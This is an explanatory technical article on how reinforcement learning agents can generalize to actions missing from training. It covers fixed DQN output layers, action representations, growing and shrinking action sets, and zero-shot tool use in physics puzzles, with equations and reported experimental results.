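# Generalization to Previously Unseen Actions in Reinforcement Learning Agents

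## What it means for an agent to meet an action it was not trained on

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a neural network that controls a program or a robot, learns from rewards which actions to take. Agents have learned to play Go and StarCraft II and to grasp objects with a robot arm. In the doctoral thesis *Decision Making in Complex Action Spaces*, Jain (2024) points out that the field's standard tests assume a list of actions that the designers chose in advance. In an Atari game, for example, the agent can move left, move right, fire and use a few other controls, and this list stays the same throughout training and use.

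Outside such tests, the list of available actions often changes. A shop adds products to the catalogue its recommender system chooses from, or an engineer gives a robot a new tool. The actions available to an agent at a given time are its action set, and an unseen action is one that was never available to the agent during training. In *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, Jain, Szot and Lim (2020) asked whether a trained agent can use such actions well without retraining, which may require an impractical amount of practice for a robot or a live recommender system.

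### States, actions, rewards and policies

Researchers usually model an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

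Take a robot on a floor of five by five cells. Its state is the cell it stands in, so there are 25 states, and its action set holds four moves: up, down, left and right. Each move shifts it by one cell, unless a wall is in the way. One cell contains a charger, and the robot receives a reward of 1 when it arrives there and 0 at every other step. The agent's goal is to make the discounted sum of its rewards as large as possible on average:

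$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. If the charger is four cells to the right and γ is 0.9, four moves right give a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73.

A policy is the learned rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. It is written π(a|s), the probability of action *a* in state *s*. For this robot, a table of 25 rows and four columns could hold the whole policy. When the state is a camera image, the table would need far too many rows, so a neural network replaces it.

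Now an engineer adds a fifth move, a jump of two cells to the right. Two jumps reach the charger and earn 0.9, so the jump is worth having. The trained robot cannot use it because of the last layer of its network.

### Why the network has no place for a fifth move

Some early networks took the state and one action as input and returned a score for that pair, so they had to run once for every action. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which takes only the state as input and has a separate output unit for each possible action. One run gives the Q-value of every action, which is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and chooses well afterwards. The games in that work had between 4 and 18 valid actions.

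The design is still textbook material. In the code that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints for Atari-style games, three convolutional layers process four stacked video frames, a further layer condenses the result into 512 numbers, and a final layer turns these into as many Q-values as there are actions. With six actions there are six outputs. The agent takes the action whose output is largest, apart from occasional random choices that serve exploration. Written out, the final layer computes

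$$Q(s, a_i) = w_i \cdot h(s) + b_i$$

where $h(s)$ stands for the 512 numbers and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are weights that belong to action $i$ alone. Everything in this network that is specific to one action therefore sits in 513 numbers. A policy network that outputs probabilities usually ends in the same kind of layer, followed by a softmax, a function that converts scores into probabilities that add up to one.

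The grid robot's network would have four such groups of weights and none for the jump. A programmer can add a fifth group, but its weights will be random because they are untrained, so the jump's score will be arbitrary. If the score happens to be highest in most cells, the robot will jump into walls. If it is never highest, the robot will never choose to jump.

The network's output slots are fixed in meaning as well as in number. The second slot means "down" only because, throughout training, the robot moved down whenever the network chose that slot, and the learning algorithm adjusted the slot's weights according to the rewards that followed. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues, 2024) identifies both constraints and measures how much a conventional model's performance drops when either one is violated.

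*Breaking the Grid* (Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues, 2026) uses a different output format for tasks with up to 10³⁶ possible actions, which are too many for one output slot per action. The network outputs one number for each component of a compound action, and the system then searches the valid actions near that point. Hoppe and colleagues tested a trained agent in a maze with 5⁴ (625) possible actions and changed the action set without retraining. Where neighbouring numbers stood for similar actions, adding two actuators lowered the median reward only from 9.58 to 8.28, but adding four lowered it to −4.48, close to the −4.95 for failing to reach the goal within 100 steps. In a maze without that regular order, adding two actuators caused complete failure. Every method they tried failed in both mazes when they shuffled the actuators, and the saved network could not be loaded when they increased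 the number of outputs. The agent can therefore reach a new action if that action extends a scale the network already uses, but the scale is fixed, like the output slots of a DQN.

### How an action set can change

An action set can change in several ways, and they do not all make a network fail for the same reason. The first is reordering. Suppose an engineer rewires the grid robot so that the signal for "up" moves it down and the signal for "down" moves it up. The robot can still make the same moves, and none of them is unseen, but it fails because its learned scores are now attached to the wrong moves.

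If the engineer replaces the four straight moves with four diagonal ones, every action is new but there are still four of them. The network runs without an error and picks among the diagonals using the scores it learned for up, down, left and right. This makes replacement easier to overlook than enlargement, where the jump is added to the old moves. After enlargement, the old scores are still usable, so the robot keeps reaching its charger in four steps for a return of 0.73, but it misses the 0.9 that the jump would bring. *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that learned to grasp with two fingers and then receives two more.

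An action set can also lose some members and gain others at the same time, so the agent faces a mix of old and new actions. When a shop drops some products and adds others, for example, its recommender has to compare products it has long experience with against products it has never offered.

Finally, a control can keep its name but change its effect. With worn wheels, the robot's "right" may move it only half of the time. The action set is the same, but the transition function has changed. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of agents that adapt during use, lists a category of changed "action semantics", in which an old action symbol no longer stands for the same intervention. The survey also puts reordering in this category, and the two are hard to tell apart from the network's side, since in both cases a familiar signal has an unfamiliar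 result. After a reordering, though, every old effect is still available under some other signal, whereas worn wheels may have removed one altogether.

Pan and colleagues classify changes more formally, by comparing each action set $A^{i}$ with the one before it, $A^{i-1}$:

| Change | Relation between the sets | Grid robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | $A^{i-1} \subset A^{i}$ | gains the jump |
| Contraction | $A^{i-1} \supset A^{i}$ | loses "left" |
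| Partial change | some members in common, neither set contains the other | loses "left", gains the jump |
| Complete change | no members in common | diagonal moves only |

This scheme does not cover reordered actions or worn wheels, because it looks only at which actions a set contains, and Pan and colleagues assume that an action has the same transition probabilities and reward in every set in which it appears. A fixed output layer can handle contraction, because a programmer can mask the outputs of the missing actions, but contraction may still change which of the remaining actions is best. Jain treats this as a separate problem from unseen actions. A cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, for example, has to work out what the strange tools do and also change plans according to which tools are there.

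### Where knowledge of a new action can come from

An agent can learn what a new action does from further training, from a description, or from its own trials.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, which changes its weights. To handle an enlarged action set, Pan and colleagues add output neurons with random weights to the part of their system that selects the action. The agent then explores with the new set, and the system learns from the results while a penalty keeps the older weights near their previous values. Fine-tuning can take a lot of practice. Jain and colleagues tested it in a physics puzzle where the agent must push a ball to a goal with tools. They took a conventional network trained on one set of tools, gave it a new final layer and trained it on another set. It needed more than a million steps to match the performance of their own method, which had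 not practiced with the new tools. A network trained from scratch needed about three million.

Their method describes each action with recordings called action observations, which are collected before the task and separately from it. A recording might be the path of a test ball that hits a tool, or images of a block from several sides. One network compresses these observations into an action representation, a vector of numbers that stands for the action. A second network, the utility function, takes the state and one action representation and returns a score. The same weights score every action, so the network does not assume a fixed number or order of actions. This makes the action an input again, as it was before DQN moved it to the output for speed.

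For the grid robot, the jump could be described by a few tracks on an empty floor, each ending two cells to the right of its start. One of Jain and colleagues' test environments is similar. An agent crosses a grid using skills, each a sequence of five moves, so there are 4⁵ or 1,024 possible skills. Recordings show where each skill leads on an empty grid. An agent that has learned to favour skills whose tracks end nearer to the goal can pick a good new skill the first time it appears. This is called zero-shot use, which means using a new action without further training or any practice on it in the task.

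An agent without a description can still press the unknown button and watch. If the robot then finds itself two cells further to the right, its record of recent experience contains the main fact about the jump, and a suitable network can act on that record. In-context adaptation is improvement that comes from the agent's record of its recent experience while its weights stay fixed. Run and Ding express the contrast with fine-tuning in symbols:

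$$\pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid o_t, C_t),\ \ \theta \text{ fixed} \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \pi_{\theta'}(a_t \mid o_t),\ \ \theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_{\theta} \mathcal{L}$$

An agent can use new experience in two ways. It can keep its weights θ fixed and choose an action from the observation $o_t$ and the record $C_t$, or it can change the weights by taking a step of size α on a loss $\mathcal{L}$ (a measure of error). Access to a record does not prove that an agent uses it to adapt, so Run and Ding propose giving the policy the same observation with two different records and checking whether its choice shifts in the direction each record implies and earns more reward with the better evidence.

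Papers use these terms differently. Sinii and colleagues call their system, Headless-AD, zero-shot because its weights do not change when new actions arrive. Under the definitions used here, it counts as adapting in context, because it practises on those actions during the task.

Which source works depends on what has changed. Reordering the actions doesn't affect a policy that reads a description of each one, because each description stays with its action. But if the wheels have worn and the recordings date from when they were new, the recordings are no longer accurate. The robot would then need new recordings, further training or its own trials. Even with trials, the record still contains entries from before the change that are now misleading, a problem central to Run and Ding's survey. The sources can also be combined. When Jain and colleagues continued to train their description-reading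 policy on the new tools, it quickly reached its best performance, while the conventional network with the new final layer was slow to catch up.

### The formal objective

An ordinary policy π(a|s) leaves the action set out of the formula because the set never varies. Jain and colleagues write the policy as π(a|s, 𝒜), where 𝒜 is whatever set of actions is available in the current episode. They divide all actions into a training pool 𝔸 and a pool of unseen actions 𝔸′. In each test episode the agent receives a set drawn from 𝔸′, and the aim is to maximise

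$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A} \subset \mathbb{A}',\; a \sim \pi}\,[R]$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's score, and $R$ is the same discounted sum of rewards as in the grid robot's case. 𝔼 is the average over the action sets that the test may draw and over the policy's choices. During training, the agent can only maximise the corresponding average over sets from 𝔸. The generalization gap is the difference between performance with training actions and with unseen ones.

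Separate pools of training and test actions prevent an agent from succeeding by memorizing which actions are good. Learning that skill 17 is good does not help in a test where skill 17 never appears, so the agent has to respond to what the actions do. Jain and colleagues split the actions of each environment into about half for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for the final test. They use the validation actions to choose settings and the best version of the policy, so the test actions do not influence any decision made during development.

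The formula does not specify how the agent learns about the actions in 𝒜. Jain and colleagues supply action observations for every action in both pools. An agent that learns by trial would instead take the record $C_t$ as input, and any reward it missed while experimenting would lower its score.

Pan and colleagues instead aim for a high average return over all the action sets the agent has met so far. An agent that masters the newest set but forgets how to use an earlier one scores poorly on this measure but may score well on the other. The difference hardly matters for a robot that will never have its old tools again, but it matters for one that may regain a missing finger.

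Safety researchers are interested in fixed repertoires, action sets chosen before deployment and not extended afterwards, because they appear to limit the harm an agent can do. This limit can come from access, when the agent has no connection to a harmful action, or from competence, when the agent could not use the action well even if someone connected it.

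## Adding actions and training further: product catalogues and growing action sets

Methods for adding actions to a trained agent grew out of work on large action sets. A large recommender system may have to choose among millions of items. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces*, Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues (2015) explained why neither of the usual network designs can handle so many. A network that scores one item at a time has to run once per item before every recommendation, and a network with one output per item grows with the catalogue.

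### Proposing a point and looking up the nearest actions

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues combined the two designs in an architecture named Wolpertinger. It needs a representation of every action before training starts. For a shop, a product's representation could be a list of numbers for its price, size and category, so that similar products lie close together.

The agent then chooses in three steps. A policy network reads the state $s$ and outputs a point $\hat a$ in the space of representations. This point usually matches no real product, so a search finds the $k$ products whose representations lie nearest to it. Finally a value network, the critic, scores these $k$ candidates in the current state, and the agent takes the one with the highest score:

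$$\hat a = f(s), \qquad a = \underset{a_j \in \text{nearest}_k(\hat a)}{\arg\max}\; Q(s, a_j)$$

The size of the policy network no longer depends on the size of the catalogue, and with approximate search, the search time grows only with the catalogue's logarithm. As Dulac-Arnold and colleagues acknowledge, Van Hasselt and Wiering had already rounded a policy's output to the nearest action in 2009, but in problems with at most 21 actions. With larger sets, rounding alone can pick the wrong action. For example, a charger for the wrong phone may lie right beside the one the customer needs, so the critic is used to distinguish them.

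A simplified calculation shows how many candidates the critic needs. Suppose each nearby action is a dud with probability $p$, worth $c$ less than the value $Q$ at the proposed point, while the values of the others range evenly from $Q - b$ to $Q + b$. On average, the best of $k$ candidates falls short of the maximum, $Q + b$, by

$$p^k(c-b) + \frac{2b}{k+1}\cdot\frac{1-p^{k+1}}{1-p}$$

With $p = 0.2$, $b = 1$ and $c = 3$, the shortfall is 1.6 for one candidate, 0.23 for ten and 0.025 for a hundred, so most of the benefit comes from the first few candidates.

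Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained the agent with deep deterministic policy gradient, an algorithm for agents with continuous actions. The critic learns from the action the agent took. Training moves the policy network's point $\hat a$ in the direction that raises the critic's score, and treats the search as part of the environment.

In the first test, the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart and balance it, with a million possible forces to choose from. It learned a good policy by taking the nearest force. When the critic scored 5,000 candidates instead, training slowed from 18 steps per second to 0.6 and did not converge in the same time. In the second test, each action was a plan of 20 moves through a grid, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 plans. Taking the nearest plan was again enough, and the search made training up to 1,250 times faster than scoring every plan.

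The third test simulated a recommender with up to 13,138 items, using data from a live system. An agent that took the nearest item failed to learn, because some items were good in many states and others in only one. An agent whose critic scored 5 or 10 per cent of the items did about as well as one that scored all of them. When the agents explored, the simulator limited them to items that were likely to be good. Without this restriction, performance on the larger catalogues was typically half as high.

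In principle, a shop could add a product to a trained Wolpertinger agent by adding one entry to the search index, with no new interaction. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues did not test this, since each of their experiments kept the same actions throughout. The agent may handle the new product poorly, because the critic would have to evaluate a representation it was not trained on. Hoppe and colleagues, who train Wolpertinger as a comparison for their own method, also point out that its critic evaluates candidates only after the search has fixed the list. A good product would therefore go unnoticed if it lay far from the points the policy proposes.

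### Learning representations from state changes

Wolpertinger also depends on someone supplying good action representations. *Learning Action Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2019) showed how an agent can learn them from the effects of its actions.

In one of their test environments, an agent in a maze has *n* actuators spaced evenly around it. Each actuator pushes the agent in the direction it points, and the agent decides at every step which to switch on. Each of the 2ⁿ combinations is an action, so 12 actuators give 4,096 actions. A final layer with 513 weights per action, like that of the Atari network in the previous section, would need about 2.1 million weights.

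Yet these actions have much in common. If the actuators are numbered like the hours on a clock, switching on 3 alone moves the agent to the right. Switching on 12, 3 and 6 moves it the same distance to the right, because 12 and 6 cancel out. Switching on 2 and 4 also moves it to the right, but 1.7 times as far. Two numbers, the horizontal and vertical displacement, describe the effect of each of the 4,096 combinations. A conventional policy has separate weights for each combination, so it has to learn about each one individually.

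Chandak and colleagues split the policy into two parts. An internal policy $\pi_i$ reads the state and picks a point $e$ in a space of action representations, and a map $f$ converts that point into an action. Each action occupies a region of the space, and its probability is the probability that the internal policy picks a point in that region:

$$\pi_o(a \mid s) = \int_{f^{-1}(a)} \pi_i(e \mid s)\, de$$

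The map learns by answering a question about the past: which action led from one state to the next? A helper network $g$ takes two successive states, $s$ and $s'$, and outputs a point $e$. The map turns this point into a guess about the action, and training reduces the error

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \hat P(a \mid s, s')\right]$$

where $\hat P(a \mid s, s')$ is the probability that $g$ and $f$ together give to the action the agent took. The agent has a record of its own actions, so it always has the right answer. When two combinations produce the same displacement, the successive states contain nothing that separates them, and $g$ has to place them together. Combinations with similar displacements end up near each other. Once training is over, the agent no longer needs $g$.

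The procedure does not use rewards. In the maze, the agent receives 100 for reaching the goal and a small penalty for every step, so for a long time its rewards contain almost no information about which way to go. Its movements, however, are informative from the first step, and a few episodes of random behaviour are enough to start building the map.

The internal policy does learn from rewards. Chandak and colleagues train it with policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's weights in the direction that raises its expected return. They prove that the internal policy's gradient, computed as if the point $e$ were the action, equals the gradient for the whole policy. The agent therefore never has to compute the integral above, and existing algorithms for continuous actions work unmodified. They also prove that training the map and the internal policy at the same time converges under standard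 assumptions, if the critic learns fastest and the internal policy slowest.

The maze experiments used 4, 8 and 12 actuators. A conventional agent performed worse as the number of actions rose from 16 to 4,096, although the goal stayed in the same place. The agent with learned representations performed well at every size. For 12 actuators, a plot of the learned representations resembled a map of the true displacements, where actuator combinations that largely cancel out are near the centre and those with the strongest push are at the edge.

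Two further tests used click records from commercial applications, one to recommend the next of 1,498 video tutorials and the other to suggest the next of 1,843 tools in an editing program. Chandak and colleagues built a statistical model of user behaviour from 29 million clicks for the tutorials and 1.75 billion for the tools, then trained the agents on it. Learned representations raised the return by up to two times for tutorials and three times for tools. These gains were measured with simulated users, and only 5 per cent of items carried any reward.

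If two controls move a robot identically but one drains the battery faster, a map learned from state changes has no basis for separating them unless the state includes the battery level. Every action in these experiments was also available from the start, so the results concern generalization within a known set.

### A set that grows

A year later, the same group studied action sets that grow. *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) defines a lifelong Markov decision process that begins with no actions. Before each episode, there is some probability that a batch of new actions joins the existing ones. Nothing else about the task changes. The paper also assumes that the reward depends only on the state, which rules out the battery problem.

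Each action corresponds to a point $e$ in a space of all possible actions, but the agent does not know this space. It sees only labels such as "action 52", so it cannot tell from the label whether the new action resembles an old one. For past experience to be useful, similar points must have similar effects, and Chandak and colleagues assume that

$$\lVert P(s' \mid s, e_i) - P(s' \mid s, e_j)\rVert_1 \le \rho\, \lVert e_i - e_j \rVert_1$$

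Here $\rho$ limits how quickly the probabilities of the next state can change across the space. In the maze, this assumes that a slightly different push leads to a slightly different place.

This assumption yields a bound on how much return an agent loses because some possible actions are not yet available. Compare an ideal policy that can use every possible action with the best policy for the actions available after $k$ changes, and let $D_k$ be the difference between their expected returns from the starting state. Then

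$$D_k \le \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\rho\,\epsilon_k$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. The proof replaces each action of the ideal policy with the nearest available one and limits the damage this does. The quantity $\epsilon_k$ therefore has to be the largest distance from any possible action to the nearest available one. The theorem itself defines $\epsilon_k$ by the gaps between available actions, which is not enough: a set of moves that all point roughly east has tiny gaps and still offers no way to go west.

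As more batches arrive from all parts of the space, $\epsilon_k$ shrinks and the loss approaches zero. Chandak and colleagues conclude that each change to the action set alters the best achievable return by a limited amount, so an agent can build on its existing policy instead of starting again. But the bound is loose. Returns can never differ by more than $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is informative only if $\rho\,\epsilon_k$ is less than $2(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. This threshold is about 0.22 in their recommender tests, where $\gamma = 0.9$, and 0.02 in their maze, where $\gamma = 0.99$.

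A second theorem covers an agent that must learn its map from representations to actions. An imperfect map adds a term $\delta_k$ to $\rho\,\epsilon_k$ in the bound. This term measures how much the next state could differ if the agent replaced the action that caused a transition with the action the map recovers from that transition. The theorem is a reason to train the map to recover actions from state changes, as in the 2019 work.

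Their algorithm, LAICA (lifelong adaptation and improvement for changing actions), alternates between the map and the policy. When a batch arrives, the agent keeps all it has learned and adds a row of weights to the map for each new action. The part of the policy that makes the decisions needs no new weights, since it outputs a point and not an action. The agent then takes random actions and records the transitions. From these it updates the map and the helper network by maximizing

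$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \hat\phi(a \mid \hat e)\right] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\varphi(\hat e \mid s, s') \,\Vert\, P(\hat e \mid s, s')\right)$$

The first term is higher when the map $\hat\phi$ recovers the right action from the point $\hat e$ that the helper network $\varphi$ proposes. The second term penalizes the helper network when its points deviate from a bell-shaped distribution chosen in advance, and λ sets the penalty's strength. After this stage, the agent freezes the map and improves its policy from rewards until the next batch arrives.

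In their experiments, Chandak and colleagues randomly divided each task's actions into five equal groups. The agent started with one group and received another after each of four equal intervals. The tasks were a maze with eight actuators (256 actions) and the two recommender problems. One baseline relearned from scratch after every change. Another kept its policy and added new outputs, as when the programmer gives the grid robot a fifth group of weights. For each algorithm, the researchers chose the best of 200 settings and ran it ten times.

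The better version of LAICA performed almost twice as well as both baselines on all three tasks. The baseline with added outputs preserved its old skills but made poor use of the new actions, and in the maze it sometimes failed. But LAICA was also ahead before the first batch arrived, so part of its advantage comes from learning faster with any large action set, even a fixed one. The random division also favours LAICA, because the new actions then resemble old ones. Chandak and colleagues do not expect their method to work well when new actions are unrelated to earlier ones, such as an entirely new category of products.

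After each change, the agent updated its map using 500 random trajectories in the maze (at most 75,000 steps, since episodes last up to 150) and 2,000 in the recommender tasks. This stage requires no rewards, but the agent must act at random. That is harmless with simulated users, whereas a real shop would have to show random products to 2,000 visitors every time its catalogue changed. The policy then needs further training with rewards.

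### Sets that also shrink

In LAICA, actions are added but never removed, and the algorithm has no way to preserve what the agent learned about earlier action sets. Pan and colleagues address both limitations with Action-Adaptive Continual Learning (AACL), which builds on the 2019 idea. An encoder turns two successive states into an action representation, a decoder turns that representation into action probabilities, and both learn by predicting the action the agent took.

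For each new action set, the agent first explores without rewards, at random in the simplest environment, and updates the encoder and decoder. It then fixes them and trains its policy on rewards. As the previous section described, the decoder gains outputs when the set expands, and a penalty holds its older weights near their previous values. When the set contracts, a mask hides the outputs of the missing actions. The penalty, a method called elastic weight consolidation, is strongest for the most important weights:

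$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{j}\sum_{k} F^{j}_{k}\left(\delta_k - \delta^{j}_{k}\right)^2$$

Here $\delta^j_k$ is the value of weight $k$ after training on an earlier action set $j$, and $F^j_k$ estimates how much the decoder's predictions for that set depend on that weight. The encoder has no such penalty, so that it can freely refine the representations.

Their simplest test takes place in an empty room in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent can turn left, turn right and move forward. A five-action version adds sidesteps to the left and right, and a seven-action version adds two diagonal moves. The agent trains for three million steps on each set, in ascending or descending order of size. Afterwards Pan and colleagues measure the average return over all three sets, with ten runs per method:

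| Method | Set grows | Set shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| AACL | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| AACL without the penalty | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Training separately on each set | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Learned masks that protect old weights | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Replay of stored experience | 0.73 | 0.11 |

An agent with permanent access to all the action sets scored 0.94. When the action set grew, plain fine-tuning came within 0.04 of AACL, so the action representations added little. However, Pan and colleagues gave the competing methods, including fine-tuning, an output for every action that would ever appear, an advantage AACL lacked.

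The difference is larger when the action set shrinks. An agent that loses its diagonal moves and sidesteps has to go back to turning and walking forward, and a policy that came to rely on the lost moves does badly. AACL reduced this drop in performance, and it kept most of its advantage over fine-tuning without the penalty. The penalty may have helped, but the error ranges with and without it overlap.

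Pan and colleagues also report how well an agent performs on a later action set before training on it, and interpret this as zero-shot generalization. When the action set grows, this measure provides little evidence about unseen actions, because the three original moves stay available and are enough to cross an empty room. An agent could therefore score well without using any new action.

In harder games, AACL fell further short of the agent with access to every action set. In Bigfish, where a fish grows by eating smaller ones, the action set shrank from nine actions to five and then three. After 15 million steps, AACL's average return was 10.0, compared with 3.0 for fine-tuning and 24.8 for the agent with full access. In the Atari game Atlantis, where the agent successively lost two of its three firing actions, AACL scored about 33,000 after nine million steps, compared with 20,000 for the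 best competing method and 297,000 for the agent with full access. Both results are based on five runs.

All this takes much more interaction than collecting LAICA's random trajectories, though the comparison is rough because the three million MiniGrid steps include learning the policy. That total is of the same order as the million or more steps that Jain and colleagues' conventional network needed to catch up on new tools.

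### Making the agent explore again

A simpler system shows why practice alone may not be enough. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026) introduced MORPHIN, which uses Q-learning without a neural network. It stores the expected return of each action in each state in a table and corrects the entry after every step. When a new action arrives, MORPHIN adds a row of zeros to the table.

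An ordinary Q-learning agent would rarely learn accurate values for the new row. It begins by acting at random, then explores less over time and mostly takes the action with the highest value. If an old action has a value of 50 in some state and the new action has 0, the agent will rarely try the new one. It can keep taking its old route for thousands of episodes even though a shortcut is available at every step.

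MORPHIN therefore resets exploration to its maximum, keeps the old values, and lets exploration fade again as the agent practises. It also adjusts the learning rate, the fraction by which each experience corrects the table:

$$\alpha^* = \alpha + (\alpha_{\max} - \alpha)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(|E| - m)}}$$

Here $E$ is the difference between the value in the table and the value that the latest step implies, and $m$, which was 5 in the experiments, is the size of error at which the learning rate is halfway between its base value $\alpha$ and its maximum. When the agent first jumps into a cell already worth 50, the table entry for the jump is still zero, so the error is far above 5 and the entry changes quickly. Once the value has settled, the errors and the learning rate fall.

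MORPHIN detects other changes by monitoring the total reward of each episode with the Page-Hinkley test, a statistical method for finding shifts in an average. This test can miss a new action, because an agent that never tries it keeps earning the same rewards. The arrival of the action itself must therefore count as a change.

de la Rosa and colleagues tested this on a grid of nine by nine cells, where the agent starts in the centre and earns 100 for reaching the goal. After 300 episodes it gained an action for jumping over obstacles, and it had 100 episodes left to learn its use. Over 1,000 runs, MORPHIN found a better route with the jump, while ordinary Q-learning kept to its old route. The headline gain in efficiency, 1.7 times, comes from a different test, in which the goal moved between corners and the action set stayed the same. MORPHIN needed about 23,300 steps there and the ordinary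 agent 40,700.

The ordinary agent is a weak baseline because its exploration never restarts. Comparing against a version that restarted exploration at the jump and kept a constant learning rate would have shown how much of the benefit comes from the reset. In a simulated traffic junction, MORPHIN recovered faster than ordinary Q-learning when traffic became heavier and the agent gained longer or more aggressive signal phases. That result does not isolate the effect of the reset either, because the traffic and the action set changed together. When traffic later eased, the Page-Hinkley test missed the change because the new rewards lay within the range of earlier ones.

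A hundred episodes is little practice, but the grid has only 81 cells. The table has a separate entry for the jump in each cell, so what the agent learns about jumping in one cell does not carry over to its neighbour. De la Rosa and colleagues leave to future work the extension to neural networks, which could share that knowledge between states.

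## Choosing among unseen tools from recordings of what they do

LAICA, AACL and MORPHIN need practice with a new action before they can use it well. Jain and colleagues replaced that practice with recordings of what each tool does. They reported that nobody had yet studied zero-shot use of new actions for policies that choose from a list of separate actions.

During training, an encoder network first learns to compress the recordings, and the policy then learns from rewards to choose tools by their action representations. Neither network's weights change when new tools arrive.

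### The test environments

The main test is a set of 12 physics puzzles inspired by the video game *The Incredible Machine*. In each one, a red ball has to reach a green goal on a two-dimensional screen. The agent can only influence the ball by placing tools such as ramps, trampolines, cannons, fans and conveyor belts in the scene. In the puzzle called Push, a blue ball falls into the scene, and the agent must steer it so that it knocks the red ball to the goal.

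The agent acts while the balls are moving. Every 40 steps of the physics simulation, it chooses a tool and where to place it, or does nothing. The puzzle ends when the ball reaches the goal, when everything stops moving, or after 30 actions. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, reaching a subgoal on the way earns 2, and most other rewards are much smaller. When Jain and colleagues removed the subgoal rewards, the agent still did well with unseen tools, but results varied more from run to run.

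Jain and colleagues produced the collection's 2,111 tools by varying the angle, size, friction or elasticity of a dozen or so basic kinds, and no two tools are within 15 degrees of each other. For the main experiments, they divided the tools by their most important property, which is the angle for most kinds, so the agent might train with ramps at some angles and be tested with ramps at others. The main test therefore covers new variants of familiar kinds, and a separate experiment covers kinds that are missing from training. *Chain REAction Tool Environment (CREATE)*, by Jain, Szot and Lim, provides the code for the puzzles and a script that scores other policies on the test tools.

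Three other environments test whether the method works outside these puzzles. In shape stacking, the agent drops up to ten blocks, one at a time, to build a tall, stable tower. In the grid test, it uses the five-move skills to cross a nine-by-nine grid through the single gap in a wall of lava. In the recommender test, it suggests products to simulated users and earns a point for each click.

| Test | Actions | Information about each action | Numbers in the representation | Actions offered per training episode |
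|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREATE | 2,111 tools | 1,024 paths of a test ball | 128 | 50 |
| Shape stacking | 810 shapes | 1,024 images from different viewpoints | 128 | 20 |
| Grid | 1,024 skills | 1,024 tracks on an empty grid | 16 | 50 |
| Recommender | 10,000 products | a vector supplied by the simulator | 16 | 500 |

The recommender tests only the policy, because the simulator already provides a representation of each product and the encoder has nothing to do.

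### From a thousand recordings to one vector

A script records each CREATE tool by launching a test ball at it 1,024 times, varying the ball's starting position, angle and speed. Each recording consists of seven successive positions of the ball. A cannon, for example, catches the ball and fires it in a fixed direction, so its recordings all end with the ball travelling the same way.

The encoder is part of an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to reproduce their input. The encoder compresses the input into a few numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the input from them. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a bell-shaped distribution over vectors instead of a single vector, and a penalty grows as this distribution becomes less like a standard one. The penalty makes the encoder less likely to store details that contribute little to the reconstruction.

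An ordinary variational autoencoder would give a tool 1,024 separate vectors, one per recording. Jain and colleagues used a hierarchical version, which Edwards and Storkey had introduced in 2017. It first encodes all the recordings of a tool, averages the results and derives from the average a single vector, $c$, for the tool. A second encoder then reads each recording together with $c$ and produces a vector $z$ for that recording alone. The decoder receives $c$, $z$ and the ball's starting position and has to reproduce the rest of its path. Training maximizes

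$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\mathcal{O}} \left\{ \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(c \mid \mathcal{O})}\left[ \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{q_\psi(z \mid o, c)} \log p(o \mid z, c) - D_{KL}\big(q_\psi(z \mid o,c) \,\Vert\, p(z \mid c)\big) \Big) \right] - D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(c \mid \mathcal{O}) \,\Vert\, p(c)\big) \right\}$$

The outer sum runs over the training tools, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of recordings for one of them. The encoder $q_\phi$ produces $c$, and the encoder $q_\psi$ produces $z$. The term $\log p(o \mid z, c)$ is high when the decoder reproduces recording $o$ accurately. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The two $D_{KL}$ terms penalize information stored in $z$ and $c$, respectively.

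$c$ comes to describe the tool because its penalty applies once per tool, whereas the penalty for $z$ applies to every recording. Suppose a ramp tilts at 30 degrees. The tilt affects all 1,024 bounces, so storing it once in $c$ incurs the smallest penalty. The ball's speed varies between launches, so it has to go into $z$.

After training, Jain and colleagues use only the mean of $c$'s distribution as the tool's action representation. For a CREATE tool, this reduces 14,336 coordinates (1,024 paths with seven positions of two numbers each) to 128 numbers. This stage uses neither the reward nor the puzzle. The vector describes how the tool deflects a ball, and the policy has to learn when that deflection is useful.

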